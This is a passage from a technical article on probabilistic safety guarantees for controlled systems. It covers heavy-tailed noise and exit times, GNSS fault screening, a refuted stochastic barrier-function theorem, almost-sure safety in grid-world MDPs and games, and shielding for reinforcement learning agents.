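| 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 48 hours | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ years | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 6 × 10⁷⁹ years | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 minutes |

Errors larger than two standard deviations are almost equally likely under both distributions, and slightly less likely under the Student distribution. An accuracy requirement that covers 95 per cent of errors therefore gives almost no information about the risk of errors larger than five standard deviations.

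Halving the noise doubles the margin in standard deviations, but the cart with Student's t noise then lasts only four minutes on average, up from half a minute. It would need its noise reduced by a factor of 18 to last an average of 48 hours.

The same difference affects any extrapolation from data. The one-in-a-billion error is only 1.7 times as large as the one-in-4,562 error if the errors are Gaussian, but 60 times as large if the tail falls as 1/x³.

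### One jump instead of a long climb

The table follows a general pattern, which mathematicians have worked out for small noise in continuous time. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, study a state that a restoring force pulls towards 0 while noise of strength ε disturbs it:

dX = −U′(X) dt + ε dL.

U(x) is the height of a valley with its lowest point at x = 0, where U = 0. L is the noise, and the safe set runs from −b to a.

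If L is Brownian motion, the continuous-time form of Gaussian noise, the state can leave only by climbing out of the valley. The noise has to work against the restoring force all the way up, and such a long run of favourable pushes is exponentially unlikely. When the rim at a is the lower one, the mean exit time for small ε is approximately

(ε√π / (U′(a)√U″(0))) · exp(2U(a)/ε²).

This result is known as Kramers' law. The mean time grows exponentially with the height U(a) divided by ε², so a slightly deeper valley or slightly weaker noise makes it much longer.

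The heavy-tailed case uses α-stable noise, which makes sudden jumps. The index α lies between 0 and 2, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. In Imkeller and Pavlyukevich's version, jumps larger than y in a given direction arrive at the rate 1/(αy^α). The noise strength multiplies each jump by ε, so a state at 0 passes a if a jump exceeds a/ε. Such jumps arrive at the rate ε^α/(αa^α), and those that carry the state past −b arrive at the rate ε^α/(αb^α). The mean exit time is the reciprocal of the total rate:

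(α/ε^α) / (1/a^α + 1/b^α).

The hard part of the proof is to show that a single jump causes the exit in the limit of small ε. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich split the noise into jumps larger than 1/√ε and a remainder. The large jumps are typically separated by times of order ε^(−α/2), while the state settles back near 0 in a time of order only |ln ε|. Almost every large jump therefore starts from near the bottom of the valley, and the remainder is too weak to move the state far between large jumps.

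The depth of the valley has dropped out of the formula, and only the distances a and b remain. For a numerical comparison, take a = b = 1 and α = 1.75, a value that the physicist Peter Ditlevsen estimated from Greenland ice-core records of past climate. (With two equal rims, the time in Kramers' law is halved.) The leading-order formulas give these mean exit times, in arbitrary units:

| Change to the system | Gaussian noise | α-stable noise, α = 1.75 |
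|---|---|---|
| None: U = x²/2, ε = 0.25 | 2 × 10⁶ | 10 |
| Valley twice as deep: U = x² | 6 × 10¹² | 10 |
| Noise halved: ε = 0.125 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 33 |

Doubling the restoring force multiplies the exit time by three million under Gaussian noise but doesn't change it under α-stable noise. Halving the α-stable noise multiplies the exit time by 2^α, which is always less than four.

Student noise with three degrees of freedom has a tail index of 3, so this theorem does not cover it. *The exit problem from the neighborhood of a global attractor* (Högele and Pavlyukevich, 2013) extends the power law to jump noise with any positive tail index. For an index of 3, halving the noise multiplies the mean exit time by about eight, which agrees with the increase from 31 seconds to four minutes.

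Under Gaussian noise the state leaves through the boundary, whereas a jump can carry it well beyond. For the cart with Student-t noise, about 13 per cent of the disturbances that exceed the margin are more than twice as large as the margin. A controller that relies on detecting a gradual approach to the wall gets no warning of these jumps. Correcting more often helped against Gaussian noise but helps little here, because a large jump arrives all at once.

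### What screening can and cannot establish

As with ocean waves, a limit on navigation errors helps only if it is below the margin. Real errors do have a limit, so they do not follow a power law for ever, and receivers discard measurements that look wrong. But if no disturbance could exceed 100 standard deviations, the Student cart would still last about 31 seconds, since nearly all its failures come from disturbances between 5 and 100 standard deviations.

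Screening can set a much lower limit. A receiver with more satellites than it needs can predict its distance from one satellite using the others, then compare the prediction with the measurement. Yan and colleagues' detector works this way, and ground stations make their own checks. If screening removed every error above the margin before it had any effect, it would restore the hard guarantee that is possible with bounded noise.

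Actual screens can themselves fail. For GPS, the rules of the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines (2019) allow a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour that a range error exceeds 4.42 times the stated accuracy bound without an alert within ten seconds. If a screen missed one in a thousand of the Student cart's dangerous disturbances, independently each time, the mean time to failure would rise from 31 seconds to 8.6 hours, but eventual failure would still be certain.

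Heavy tails also make screening harder, because a large error need not be a fault. Suppose a test of one range is allowed a false-alarm probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, the total vertical allowance in Yan and colleagues' simulations. The threshold can be 4.6 standard deviations if ordinary errors are Gaussian, but it has to be 48 if they follow the Student distribution. Keeping it at 4.6 in the Student case would cause a false alarm about once in 250 tests, and pilots would abandon many approaches unnecessarily.

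Comparing satellites with each other works best when only one of them is wrong. In 2002, according to Yan and colleagues, a wrong atmospheric correction gave several GPS satellites range errors of up to 16 metres over several days. Their method covers up to two simultaneous faults when it uses GPS and Galileo, and the failure of a whole system. It assumes a fault probability of 10⁻⁵ per approach for each satellite and 10⁻⁴ for each system. With a vertical risk budget of 9.8 × 10⁻⁸, dangerous errors may go undetected in at most about one in a thousand system failures, even if nothing else uses the budget. If system failures were ten times as common as assumed, the same detector could exceed the budget.

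Tests cannot confirm such small probabilities directly. In the GPS-only simulation with Gaussian bounds, no error exceeded its protection level in 41,472 cases. This is consistent with any failure probability up to about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per case, hundreds of times the permitted risk. The simulation also drew its orbit and clock errors from the measured distribution, so it could not include a kind of fault that did not occur in those three years.

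Screening can therefore lower the failure rate by a large factor, and tests with injected faults can measure how often it misses known kinds of fault. The overall failure rate still depends on assumptions about how often faults occur and how errors behave beyond the data. Inside GNSS concludes that engineers can only assume or "assert" that the conditions for a guaranteed bound hold. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) likewise expresses minimum performance in "statistical values under given assumptions".

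## A barrier-function theorem that turned out false: when a continuous random process can stay inside a set

With continuous control, there is no wait between a disturbance and its correction, so some systems can stay inside a bounded set forever with probability one, even under Gaussian noise that never weakens. The conditions for this are easy to get wrong. In 2021 the journal *Automatica* published a false theorem stating that a mild condition on the controller was enough to guarantee such safety.

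### Brownian motion and stochastic differential equations

Brownian motion, W(t), is the limit of a sum of independent Gaussian disturbances as the time steps shrink to zero. It starts at zero and its path has no jumps. Its change over any period of length Δ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance Δ, and is independent of everything before that period.

A stochastic differential equation combines this noise with a steady motion:

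dx = μ(x) dt + σ(x) dW.

Over a very short period Δ, the state changes by about μΔ + σ√Δ·Z, where Z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one. The drift μ includes the control, and σ is the strength of the noise.

Most of the difficulty comes from noise scaling with the square root of time. If μ and σ both equal 1, in a ten-thousandth of a second the drift moves the state by 0.0001, while the noise typically moves it by 0.01. Over short enough periods, noise moves the state much more than any fixed drift does, so a state very close to an edge is likely to touch it before a moderate drift can move the state away.

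Functions of the state need one extra rule. If h is a smooth function of x, Itô's lemma gives its drift as

h′(x)μ + ½σ²h″(x).

The second term appears because the square of a noise step averages σ²Δ, which is of the same order as the drift's contribution. For a function that curves upwards, such as 1/x, equal random steps up and down raise its average value.

### Zero barriers and reciprocal barriers

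Let h be positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, like the barrier functions used for the cart under bounded noise. Without noise, a system that starts inside the set stays there if h never decreases at a rate greater than its current value. At time t, h is then at least h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which is always positive.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended this idea to Brownian noise in two ways.

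- A zero barrier uses h itself. The controller must keep the drift of h at −h or above.
- A reciprocal barrier uses a function B that grows to infinity at the edge, such as 1/h. The controller must keep the drift of B at or below α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Clark stated that either condition keeps the system in the safe set for ever with probability one. Both conditions are linear in the control, so a computer can find the best action that satisfies them by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment. The zero barrier also seemed to need only a bounded control input, and because h is still defined outside the safe set, a controller can use it to return after leaving the set.

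The Scopus database lists 94 citations of Clark's paper. At least five later works relied on its zero-barrier guarantee, including work on networks of cooperating machines and on robots whose position is uncertain. Clark's paper also uses the same theorem in its results for systems in which the control affects h only indirectly, and for zero barriers with noisy sensors.

### A counterexample with no control at all

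Oswin So, Clark himself and Chuchu Fan refuted the zero-barrier theorem in 2023, in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their example is Brownian motion, dx = dW, with the safe set x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The drift of h is zero, which is at least −x everywhere in the safe set, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem would therefore imply that Brownian motion never becomes negative. But Brownian motion that starts at x = 1 reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, within 100 units with probability 0.92, and eventually with probability one.

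*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022, revised 2024) gives an example with a control. With the edge of the safe set at zero, the control u = −x turns the system into dx = −x dt + c dW. The drift of h is then exactly −h, the lowest value that the condition allows. A state that starts at the edge has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero at every later time, so at each such time it is outside the safe set with probability one half.

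The condition restricts the average of h. In this example, the average decays like e⁻ᵗ from any positive starting value, so it stays positive, but many individual paths can still cross the edge.

### Where the induction breaks

Clark's proof compares h with a simpler process U that is supposed to stay below it. U starts at a low level θ and changes only while h is below θ. During those times, U receives the same noise as h and drifts down at rate θ, which is at least as fast as the condition allows h to drift down.

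The proof then uses induction over the periods between crossings of θ. If U is no higher than h at the start of a period, it is no higher at the end, so the comparison carries over to the next period. A standard inequality shows that U falls below −ε before time t with probability at most θt/ε. Since θ can be arbitrarily small, h would almost never fall below −ε either.

This works only if the periods together cover all of time, and for Brownian motion they do not. Once the path reaches θ, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period that follows, however short. A moment after the path reaches θ, it is below θ with probability 1/2, by symmetry. By Blumenthal's zero–one law, an event that depends only on the immediate future has probability zero or one, so the path dips below θ immediately with probability one. The same argument applies to the next upward crossing and the next downward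 one. The first, second and millionth crossings all happen at the same instant, so the induction never gets past that instant.

Tanaka's formula supplies the missing term. It involves the local time L of h at θ, a measure of how intensively the path has visited that level. Until h reaches zero, the correct comparison is

min(h, θ) ≥ U − L/2.

Every visit to θ increases L. For Brownian motion, L is typically of order √t after time t, and choosing a smaller θ does not make L small. The comparison therefore allows h to fall well below U.

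### Why the reciprocal barrier survives

Clark had proved the reciprocal theorem with the same faulty induction, but this theorem is true. If h never exceeds some number c, a short argument is enough. The drift of B is then at most A = α(c), so the expected value of B at time t is at most B(0) + At, provided that we stop the process when B reaches a high level K. By Markov's inequality, the probability that B reaches K before time t is at most

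(B(0) + At)/K.

The process can reach the edge only if B passes every level K, and this bound tends to zero as K grows. The probability of reaching the edge before time t is therefore zero for every t. For example, if B = 1/h, B(0) = 2, A = 1 and t = 100, the probability of coming within a millionth of the edge is at most about one in 10,000.

So, Clark and Fan prove the theorem without an upper limit on h. Their comparison also involves local time, here at the starting level of B, but the proof still works. Over any finite period, this local time stays below some finite number M with probability as close to one as desired. Adding M to B still leaves B infinitely far from its value at the edge, whereas a zero barrier starts only a finite distance from its value there.

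In *Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'* (*Automatica*, 2025), Clark agreed that the zero-barrier theorem is incorrect and published a corrected proof of the reciprocal-barrier theorem.

### How fast the push must grow

The true theorem demands much more of the controller. For B = 1/h, Itô's lemma turns the reciprocal condition into

μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h),

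where μ and σ are now the drift and noise strength of h. Near the edge the inward drift has to be about σ²/h, which grows without limit.

In *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Meng and colleagues compare the system dx = (x + u) dt + σ dW, which must stay below x = 1, with and without noise. Without noise, an inward push of 1 is always enough to satisfy the reciprocal condition. With σ = 0.1, the controller needs a push of about 2 at a distance of 0.01 from the edge, 11 at 0.001 and 101 at 0.0001.

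An unlimited push is necessary here but, as the introduction noted, not sufficient. So, Clark and Fan consider a process dh = μ dt + σ dW in which

μ/σ² = γ/hᵖ,

so that γ sets the strength of the push and p sets how steeply it grows towards the edge. Their result has three parts:

- If p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2, h never reaches zero, with probability one.
- If p is greater than 1 and γ is positive, h never reaches zero either.
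- If p is less than 1, and the noise does not fade near the edge, h reaches zero with positive probability.

The calculation behind this uses a function s(h) whose drift is zero. Itô's lemma shows that its slope must be exp(−2∫(μ/σ²)dh). Because the average of s does not change, the probability that a process starting at x reaches a low level a before a high level b is

(s(b) − s(x)) / (s(b) − s(a)).

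For p = 1, the slope of s is h^(−2γ). If γ is 1/2 or more, s(a) falls to minus infinity as a approaches zero, and the probability of reaching a goes to zero. If γ is smaller, s(a) has a finite limit and the probability stays positive. The table gives the results for a start at h = 0.5.

| γ (with p = 1) | Reaches 0.001 before 1 | Reaches 0.000001 before 1 | Reaches 0 before 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no push) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
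| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |

A push of h^(−1/2) with σ = 1 also grows without limit at the edge, but p is only 1/2. By the same formula, the process reaches zero before 1 with probability 0.15.

The letter by So, Clark and Fan also states that h stays above some positive level in the two safe cases. This claim is too strong, because at p = 1 and γ = 1/2 the process comes arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, and the letter's own appendix shows the same behaviour for p above 1.

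The standard example with p = 1 is the Bessel process, which is the distance R of a Brownian motion in d dimensions from a fixed point. Nothing pushes the moving particle away from the point, but a small sideways step of length ℓ raises its distance from R to about R + ℓ²/(2R). There are d − 1 sideways directions, so

dR = ((d − 1)/(2R)) dt + dW,

and γ = (d − 1)/2. The threshold of 1/2 corresponds to two dimensions. Brownian motion on a plane never hits a given point other than its start, though it comes as close as one likes. On a line it hits every point. In three dimensions γ is 1, and a particle that starts at distance r has only a probability a/r of ever coming within a smaller distance a.

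The barrier 1/h therefore requires γ = 1, twice the minimum. Clark's definition also permits 1/hᵏ for any positive k, and the same calculation then requires γ = (1 + k)/2. A designer can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 by choosing k small enough, but the push still has to grow like σ²/h.

With such a push at both walls, a cart under continuous control would stay between them forever with probability one, even though the noise is Gaussian and never fades. The geometric bound that showed the earlier cart would eventually fail does not apply here, because the probability of failure in every block of time is zero.

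### Noise that vanishes across the edge

A bounded push can be enough if the noise disappears at the edge. Viability theory studies when it is enough. In *Almost sure stabilizability of controlled degenerate diffusions*, Bardi and Cesaroni call a closed set viable if, from every starting point in it, some control keeps the state in the set at all times with probability one. Aubin and Da Prato studied such questions for random processes earlier, and Bardi and Jensen found a geometric test for arbitrary closed sets under controlled noise.

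The test is simple on the half-line x ≥ 0. At the point 0, for every number Y, the controller must have some action with

μ + ½σ²Y ≥ 0.

Since Y can be arbitrarily negative, no bounded drift can satisfy this while σ stays above zero. The controller needs an action that removes the noise at 0 and leaves a drift that does not point outwards. The framework lets the control change the noise as well as the drift, which suits a machine that shakes less when it moves slowly.

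In more dimensions, noise may act along the edge but not across it. Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand (2018), in *Stochastic invariance of closed sets with non-Lipschitz coefficients*, give an exact criterion for a process without further control, dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW. Let C = σσᵀ be the covariance matrix of the noise, and let n be an outward normal, a vector that points straight out of the set. Under some smoothness and growth conditions, the process can stay in the set for ever with probability one, from every starting point in it, exactly when two things hold at each point of the edge:

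1. Cn = 0, so the noise has no component across the edge.
2. The drift b, after a correction for the way the noise changes along its own directions, does not point outwards.

A disc shows why the drift needs correcting. Take the disc of radius 1 and let the noise act only at right angles to the radius, with strength s times the distance r from the centre. It never pushes directly outwards. But a straight sideways step from the edge of a disc ends slightly outside it, just as sideways steps took the Bessel process away from its fixed point. By Itô's lemma,

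d(r²) = (2X·b + s²r²) dt.

The noise term has cancelled, so r changes smoothly. With no drift, r grows in proportion to e^(s²t/2), and a state that starts on the edge leaves the disc immediately. An inward drift of s²/2 at the edge exactly offsets this growth and keeps the state in the disc with probability one. For s = 0.2, this drift is a speed of 0.02.

The square-root process, a common model in mathematical finance, is a second example:

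dX = b(X) dt + η√X dW.

The noise vanishes at X = 0. Abi Jaber and colleagues show that X can stay in the set X ≥ 0 exactly when b(0) ≥ 0, so zero drift at the edge is enough. Earlier criteria did not cover this process because the slope of √X is infinite at 0.

Staying at or above zero differs from never touching zero. Near the edge μ/σ² is b(0)/(η²X), so p = 1 and γ = b(0)/η². If b(0) is positive, the threshold of So, Clark and Fan says that X never touches zero exactly when

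b(0) ≥ η²/2,

which is known as the Feller condition. For η = 0.4, the drift at zero must be at least 0.08. With a drift of 0.05 the process touches zero from time to time but never goes below it. Whether that counts as safe depends on what the edge represents. A tank may run empty without damage, but a car that touches a crash barrier has already had an accident.

These guarantees require the noise across the edge of the set to be exactly zero there. Bardi and Cesaroni observe that the strong form of stability they study never holds for a process with noise in every direction. If the noise does not fade near the edge, as with wind on a car nearing the edge of its lane, a bounded push cannot keep the system safe with probability one.

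### What a real controller loses

The reciprocal barrier condition requires an inward speed of σ²/h at distance h from the edge, which grows without limit as h shrinks, but a motor has a maximum force. If σ is 0.1 metres per square root of a second and the machine can manage at most 1 metre per second, it cannot satisfy the condition within a centimetre of the edge. The proof therefore fails near the edge, where it is most needed.

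A computer also updates its commands at intervals. Suppose it updates them a hundred times a second, holding each command until the next, and the noise typically moves the state by a centimetre between updates. With the push that the barrier prescribes, the probability of touching the edge before the next update is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ from 5 centimetres away and 0.09 from 1 centimetre away. Closer still, it approaches e⁻² ≈ 0.135, even if the motor has unlimited strength. As the state nears the edge, the increase in the push cancels the effect of the shorter distance.

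The dangerous strip narrows only with the square root of the update interval, so updating a hundred times as often makes it ten times narrower. With constant noise and periodic updates, a cart on a track of finite width is again certain to fail, as the first cart was. Practically every modern controller is digital, but Nishimura and Hoshino leave digital control, which they describe as critical for practical use, to future work.

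### Bounded control and a probability below one

The refuted zero-barrier condition still gives a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues consider a controller that keeps the drift of h at −kh or above, where k is a positive constant, and let c be the largest value of h in the safe set. The probability of staying safe until time T is then at least

(h(0)/c)·e^(−kT).

(Their paper prints cT in the exponent, but its derivation gives kT.) For k = 1, the condition in Clark's theorem, a system that starts where h is half its largest value has at least an 18 per cent chance of surviving one unit of time. For ten units, the lower bound is 0.002 per cent. If h has no largest value, as on the half-line, the bound is zero.

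Wang and colleagues propose a stricter condition, that the drift of h is never negative. The probability of staying safe for ever is then at least h(0)/c. However, no controller with bounded control can meet this condition throughout a bounded set under persistent noise, because the state is certain to leave such a set eventually, and the condition would imply a positive chance that it never does. The problem is clearest at the peak of h, where a small push in any direction has no first-order effect on h and noise can only lower it.

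Nishimura and Hoshino use a condition that accounts for the strength of the noise. In one dimension, it requires the drift of h to be at least ½b(σh′)² for some positive b. The expected value of e^(−bh) then never rises. Since e^(−bh) equals 1 at the edge, the probability of ever reaching the edge is at most e^(−b·h(0)).

On a half-line with constant noise c and a maximum push U, the best available b is 2U/c². For c = 0.1 and U = 1, b is 200, with these guarantees:

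| Starting distance from the edge | Probability of staying safe for ever |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 0.865 |
| 0.05 | at least 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | at least 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

So with a modest, constant push away from the boundary, a process that starts only a short distance from it is very likely to stay inside the set. The ratio of Wang and colleagues gives the same figures with the bounded barrier 1 − e^(−bx), so the two approaches agree in this case.

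The half-line is a favourable case, because a steady push can carry the state away from the edge for ever. In a bounded set, the state cannot keep moving away from the edge. Nishimura and Hoshino's guarantee for bounded control in such a set covers only a single visit to the strip near the edge, which ends when the state leaves the safe set or returns to the interior. They call this "transiently safe". Every later visit brings a new risk. All ten runs in their two simulated examples stayed safe, but ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26 per cent.

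The risks of repeated visits can be added up exactly for a simple controller that always pushes towards the middle of a track with speed U. If the walls are a distance ℓ from the middle, the mean time to failure from a start in the middle is

(c²/(2U²))·(e^(2Uℓ/c²) − 1) − ℓ/U.

With c = 0.1 metres per square root of a second, U = 1 metre per second and walls 10 centimetres from the middle, this comes to 28 days. Moving the walls out to 20 centimetres raises it to 37 million years.

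## Grid worlds and finite games: when safety with probability one can be computed exactly

When a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find every state from which some policy keeps the system safe forever with probability one. A small example can be done by hand.

### A robot beside a pit

A robot moves on a four-by-four grid, with columns a to d from west to east and rows 1 to 4 from south to north. An L-shaped pit covers cells a1, a2, a3, b1 and c1. At each step the policy commands a move north, south, east or west. The robot makes that move with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, so a command to go north sometimes sends it east or west. If a wall is in the way, the robot stays where it is.

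The algorithm keeps a list of cells that may be safe, starting with the eleven cells outside the pit. In each round it deletes every cell where all four commands risk moving the robot to a cell that is not on the list. It stops after a round without deletions.

On this grid, each round deletes the cells with at least two neighbours off the list. If only one neighbour is off the list, the robot can move directly away from it, because slips only go sideways. If two or more are off the list, every command risks entering at least one of them.

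Round 1 deletes b2, which has pit cells to the west and south. Round 2 deletes b3 and c2, which each border b2 and one pit cell. Round 3 deletes c3, which borders b3 and c2, and round 4 deletes nothing.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| **3** | pit | round 2 | round 3 | safe |
| **2** | pit | round 1 | round 2 | safe |
| **1** | pit | pit | pit | safe |

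From each of the seven remaining cells, the robot has a command that is certain to keep it among the seven, so a policy that uses only such commands never leads into the pit. Cell c3 does not touch the pit, but it is not one of the seven because slips can take the robot from c3 to b3, then to b2 and then into the pit. Under the best policy, the robot falls in with probability 1/830 from c3, 1/83 from b3 or c2, and about 1/9 from b2.

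*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) gives the algorithm in a form that also covers games against an opponent. Every round but the last deletes at least one state, so the algorithm always stops on a finite system, whereas the similar iteration for the cart under bounded noise could go on forever. If each round re-examines the whole system, the running time can grow with the square of the system's size.

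The running time becomes linear in the number of possible transitions if the program stores, for each state, the actions that might lead there, and counts how many usable actions each state still has. When it deletes a state, it removes the actions stored for that state and lowers the counts of the states that relied on them. It then deletes any state whose count has reached zero. The program therefore handles each possible transition only once, and the robot's grid has at most 132 of them (eleven cells, four commands and three outcomes).

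### Why only the possible transitions matter

Two facts about finite Markov decision processes explain why the algorithm can ignore the sizes of the probabilities.

A policy is safe with probability one exactly when no finite path into an unsafe state has positive probability under that policy. Any failure happens at a definite step, so it follows exactly one finite path ending at the first unsafe state. There are only finitely many such paths of each length, so the failure probability is the sum of their probabilities. This sum is zero exactly when every such path has probability zero.

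Safety with probability one depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The probability of a finite path is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the system's probabilities for its transitions, so it is positive exactly when every factor is positive. Reducing the chance of a slip from 0.1 to one in a billion therefore leaves the same seven cells safe, although it makes a fall from c3 far less likely.

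The algorithm also never deletes a safe state. Let q be the smallest positive transition probability. If the algorithm deletes a state in round k, every action there leads with probability at least q to an unsafe state or one deleted in an earlier round. By induction, a system starting from that state fails within k steps with probability at least qᵏ under any policy. For c3 this gives a lower bound of 0.1³ = 0.001, close to the true minimum of 0.0012.

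### Reaching a goal is different

Suppose the robot also has to reach a charger in cell d4. There are now several ways to "win":

- **Surely:** every possible path reaches the charger. On a dry floor, where the robot never slips, one move north from d3 is enough.
- **Almost surely:** the robot reaches the charger with probability one, but some endless path misses it. On the slippery floor, this is the best that a robot in d3 can do. It must keep pushing east against the wall, because every other command risks a slip or a move into c3. Slips carry it up and down column d until it reaches d4, after 30 steps on average. It could in principle push against the wall forever, but that has probability zero.
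- **With positive probability:** the robot may reach the charger, but every policy leaves some chance that it never does. This is the situation in c3.

To eliminate the risk of falling into the pit, the robot has to give up the command to go north from d3, which succeeds at once four times out of five. A robot that repeats this command until it leaves d3, and then plays as safely as possible, falls into the pit with probability only 1/7,470.

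Sure and almost-sure winning can differ when a robot must reach a charger, because the robot fails only by following an endless path, and endless paths can have probability zero even when each of their steps is possible. The two are equivalent when the robot must avoid a pit, because any possible fall happens after finitely many steps and so has positive probability.

### Hide-or-run: probabilities close to one but never equal to it

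When two players move at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, a player may need to randomize to win with probability one. In an example from de Alfaro and colleagues, one player throws snowballs at two windows, one per round, and the opponent stands behind one of the windows. An opponent who knows the thrower's fixed plan can always dodge, but a thrower who picks the window by coin toss hits with probability 1/2 each round, and so eventually hits with probability one.

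Simultaneous moves also create a new kind of winning. A player wins limit-surely if, for every ε above zero, some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every opponent. The standard example is hide-or-run, in which a runner hides behind a hill and wants to get home, while an opponent waits with a single snowball. Each round has four possible outcomes:

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
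|---|---|---|
| **Runner hides** | another round | the snowball is gone, and the runner gets home |
| **Runner runs** | the runner gets home | the snowball hits the runner, who loses |

Suppose the runner runs with probability p in every round. If the opponent never throws, the runner gets home with probability one. If the opponent throws in some round, the runner is in the open in that round with probability p. The runner therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − p. A smaller p raises this bound but makes the game longer against an opponent who keeps waiting. With p = 0.01, the bound is 99 per cent and such a game lasts 100 rounds on average.

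No strategy gets the runner home with probability one. A runner who never runs will never get home if the opponent keeps waiting. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner runs with some positive probability r, and an opponent who throws in that round hits the runner with probability r.

The opponent does not need to know the runner's strategy. The opponent can throw with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, as long as the snowball remains. These are the failure probabilities of the ageing machine in the introduction, so the opponent has an even chance of never throwing. A runner who never runs then stays behind the hill forever with probability 1/2, and any other runner risks being hit. *Beyond Optimality* (2026) describes hide-or-run as a standard example in which the safety player, here the opponent, has a "hyperoptimal" strategy.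 The opponent always has some chance of success, but a sufficiently cautious runner can make it as small as desired.

According to *A survey of stochastic omega regular games*, the three kinds of winning (sure, almost-sure and limit-sure) all differ in games with simultaneous moves. If the players take turns, almost-sure and limit-sure winning are the same, and if the game also involves no chance, all three are the same.

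For a player whose only goal is safety, the three coincide even with simultaneous moves. Suppose the algorithm keeps a state only if the controller has a move that keeps the game on the list whatever the opponent does. From a state that survives, the controller stays safe for certain by using such moves, without randomizing. From a deleted state, the opponent has a reply to each of the controller's moves that may take the game off the list. If the opponent chooses among all replies with equal probability, has at most m replies in any state, and the algorithm deleted the state in round k, the controller fails with probability at least (q/m)ᵏ. This bound holds for every controller strategy, so none can bring the probability of safety arbitrarily close to one.

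### Shielding a learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, which is dangerous near a pit. A shield is a program that restricts the agent to actions that keep it inside the computed safe region. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or replace a dangerous action after the agent chooses it.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced this method for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They specify what the environment can do without assigning probabilities, then solve the resulting game against it. One example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to two litres a second may flow in, so the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

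They also trained a robot to visit coloured regions in a 9 × 9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. A second robot, in a 15 × 9 grid, had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first robot and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, the penalty for breaking a rule. The shielded robots also tended to learn faster. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

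A shield can be very restrictive, however. In the robot's grid it would allow only 10 of the 28 commands in the seven safe cells, and in six of those cells the robot could only push away from the danger and wait for a slip. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. One test used a 5 × 3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that moved at random fell in with probability 0.733, and one that only pursued its reward fell in with probability 0.125. The classical shield reduced both figures to zero, but allowed only 11.6 per cent of the first agent's actions and 2 per cent of the second's.

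With zero tolerance for failure, the classical shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any tolerance strictly between zero and one, no shield can in general enforce the tolerance without interfering with some acceptable policy. In an example with a tolerance of 0.5, a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one room fails with probability 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in. Allowing the deadly door in both rooms lets some agents exceed the tolerance, while blocking it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy.

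The shields therefore stay within the tolerance but block some acceptable policies. In the corridor, with a tolerance of 0.1, the shield that learns while it runs allowed 20.4 per cent of the reward-seeking agent's actions, ten times as many as the classical shield. The agent then fell in with probability 0.1, the full tolerance.

A simpler method limits the risk of each action separately. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the shield allows an action if the best possible play afterwards would keep the probability of ever failing below a threshold. On a slippery floor beside lava, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents had few accidents, while an unshielded agent kept having them throughout training.

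Such a threshold does not limit the total risk. In the robot's grid, moving north from d3 has a risk of 1/8,300, so a shield with a threshold of 0.001 would allow it every time. A robot that shuttled between d3 and d4 would take this risk on every move north and eventually fall in with probability one. With a threshold of zero, the risks cannot add up. Pranger and Könighofer used zero in a second grid, where the shielded agent persistently avoided a hostile pursuer.

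### When cells and rounding change the answer

These computations are exact for a finite model, but positions and speeds are continuous, so engineers often divide the range of states into cells and compute the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Small errors in this step can completely change the answer.

The first cart moves on a flat track with walls at −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. If the track is divided into 20 cells and each action is a choice of aiming point, even the best action, aiming for the middle, fails with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the algorithm correctly deletes all 20 cells in the first round. But if the program drops transitions with probabilities below one in a million to save memory, aiming for the middle appears to carry no risk, and the algorithm deletes nothing and wrongly classifies every cell as safe.

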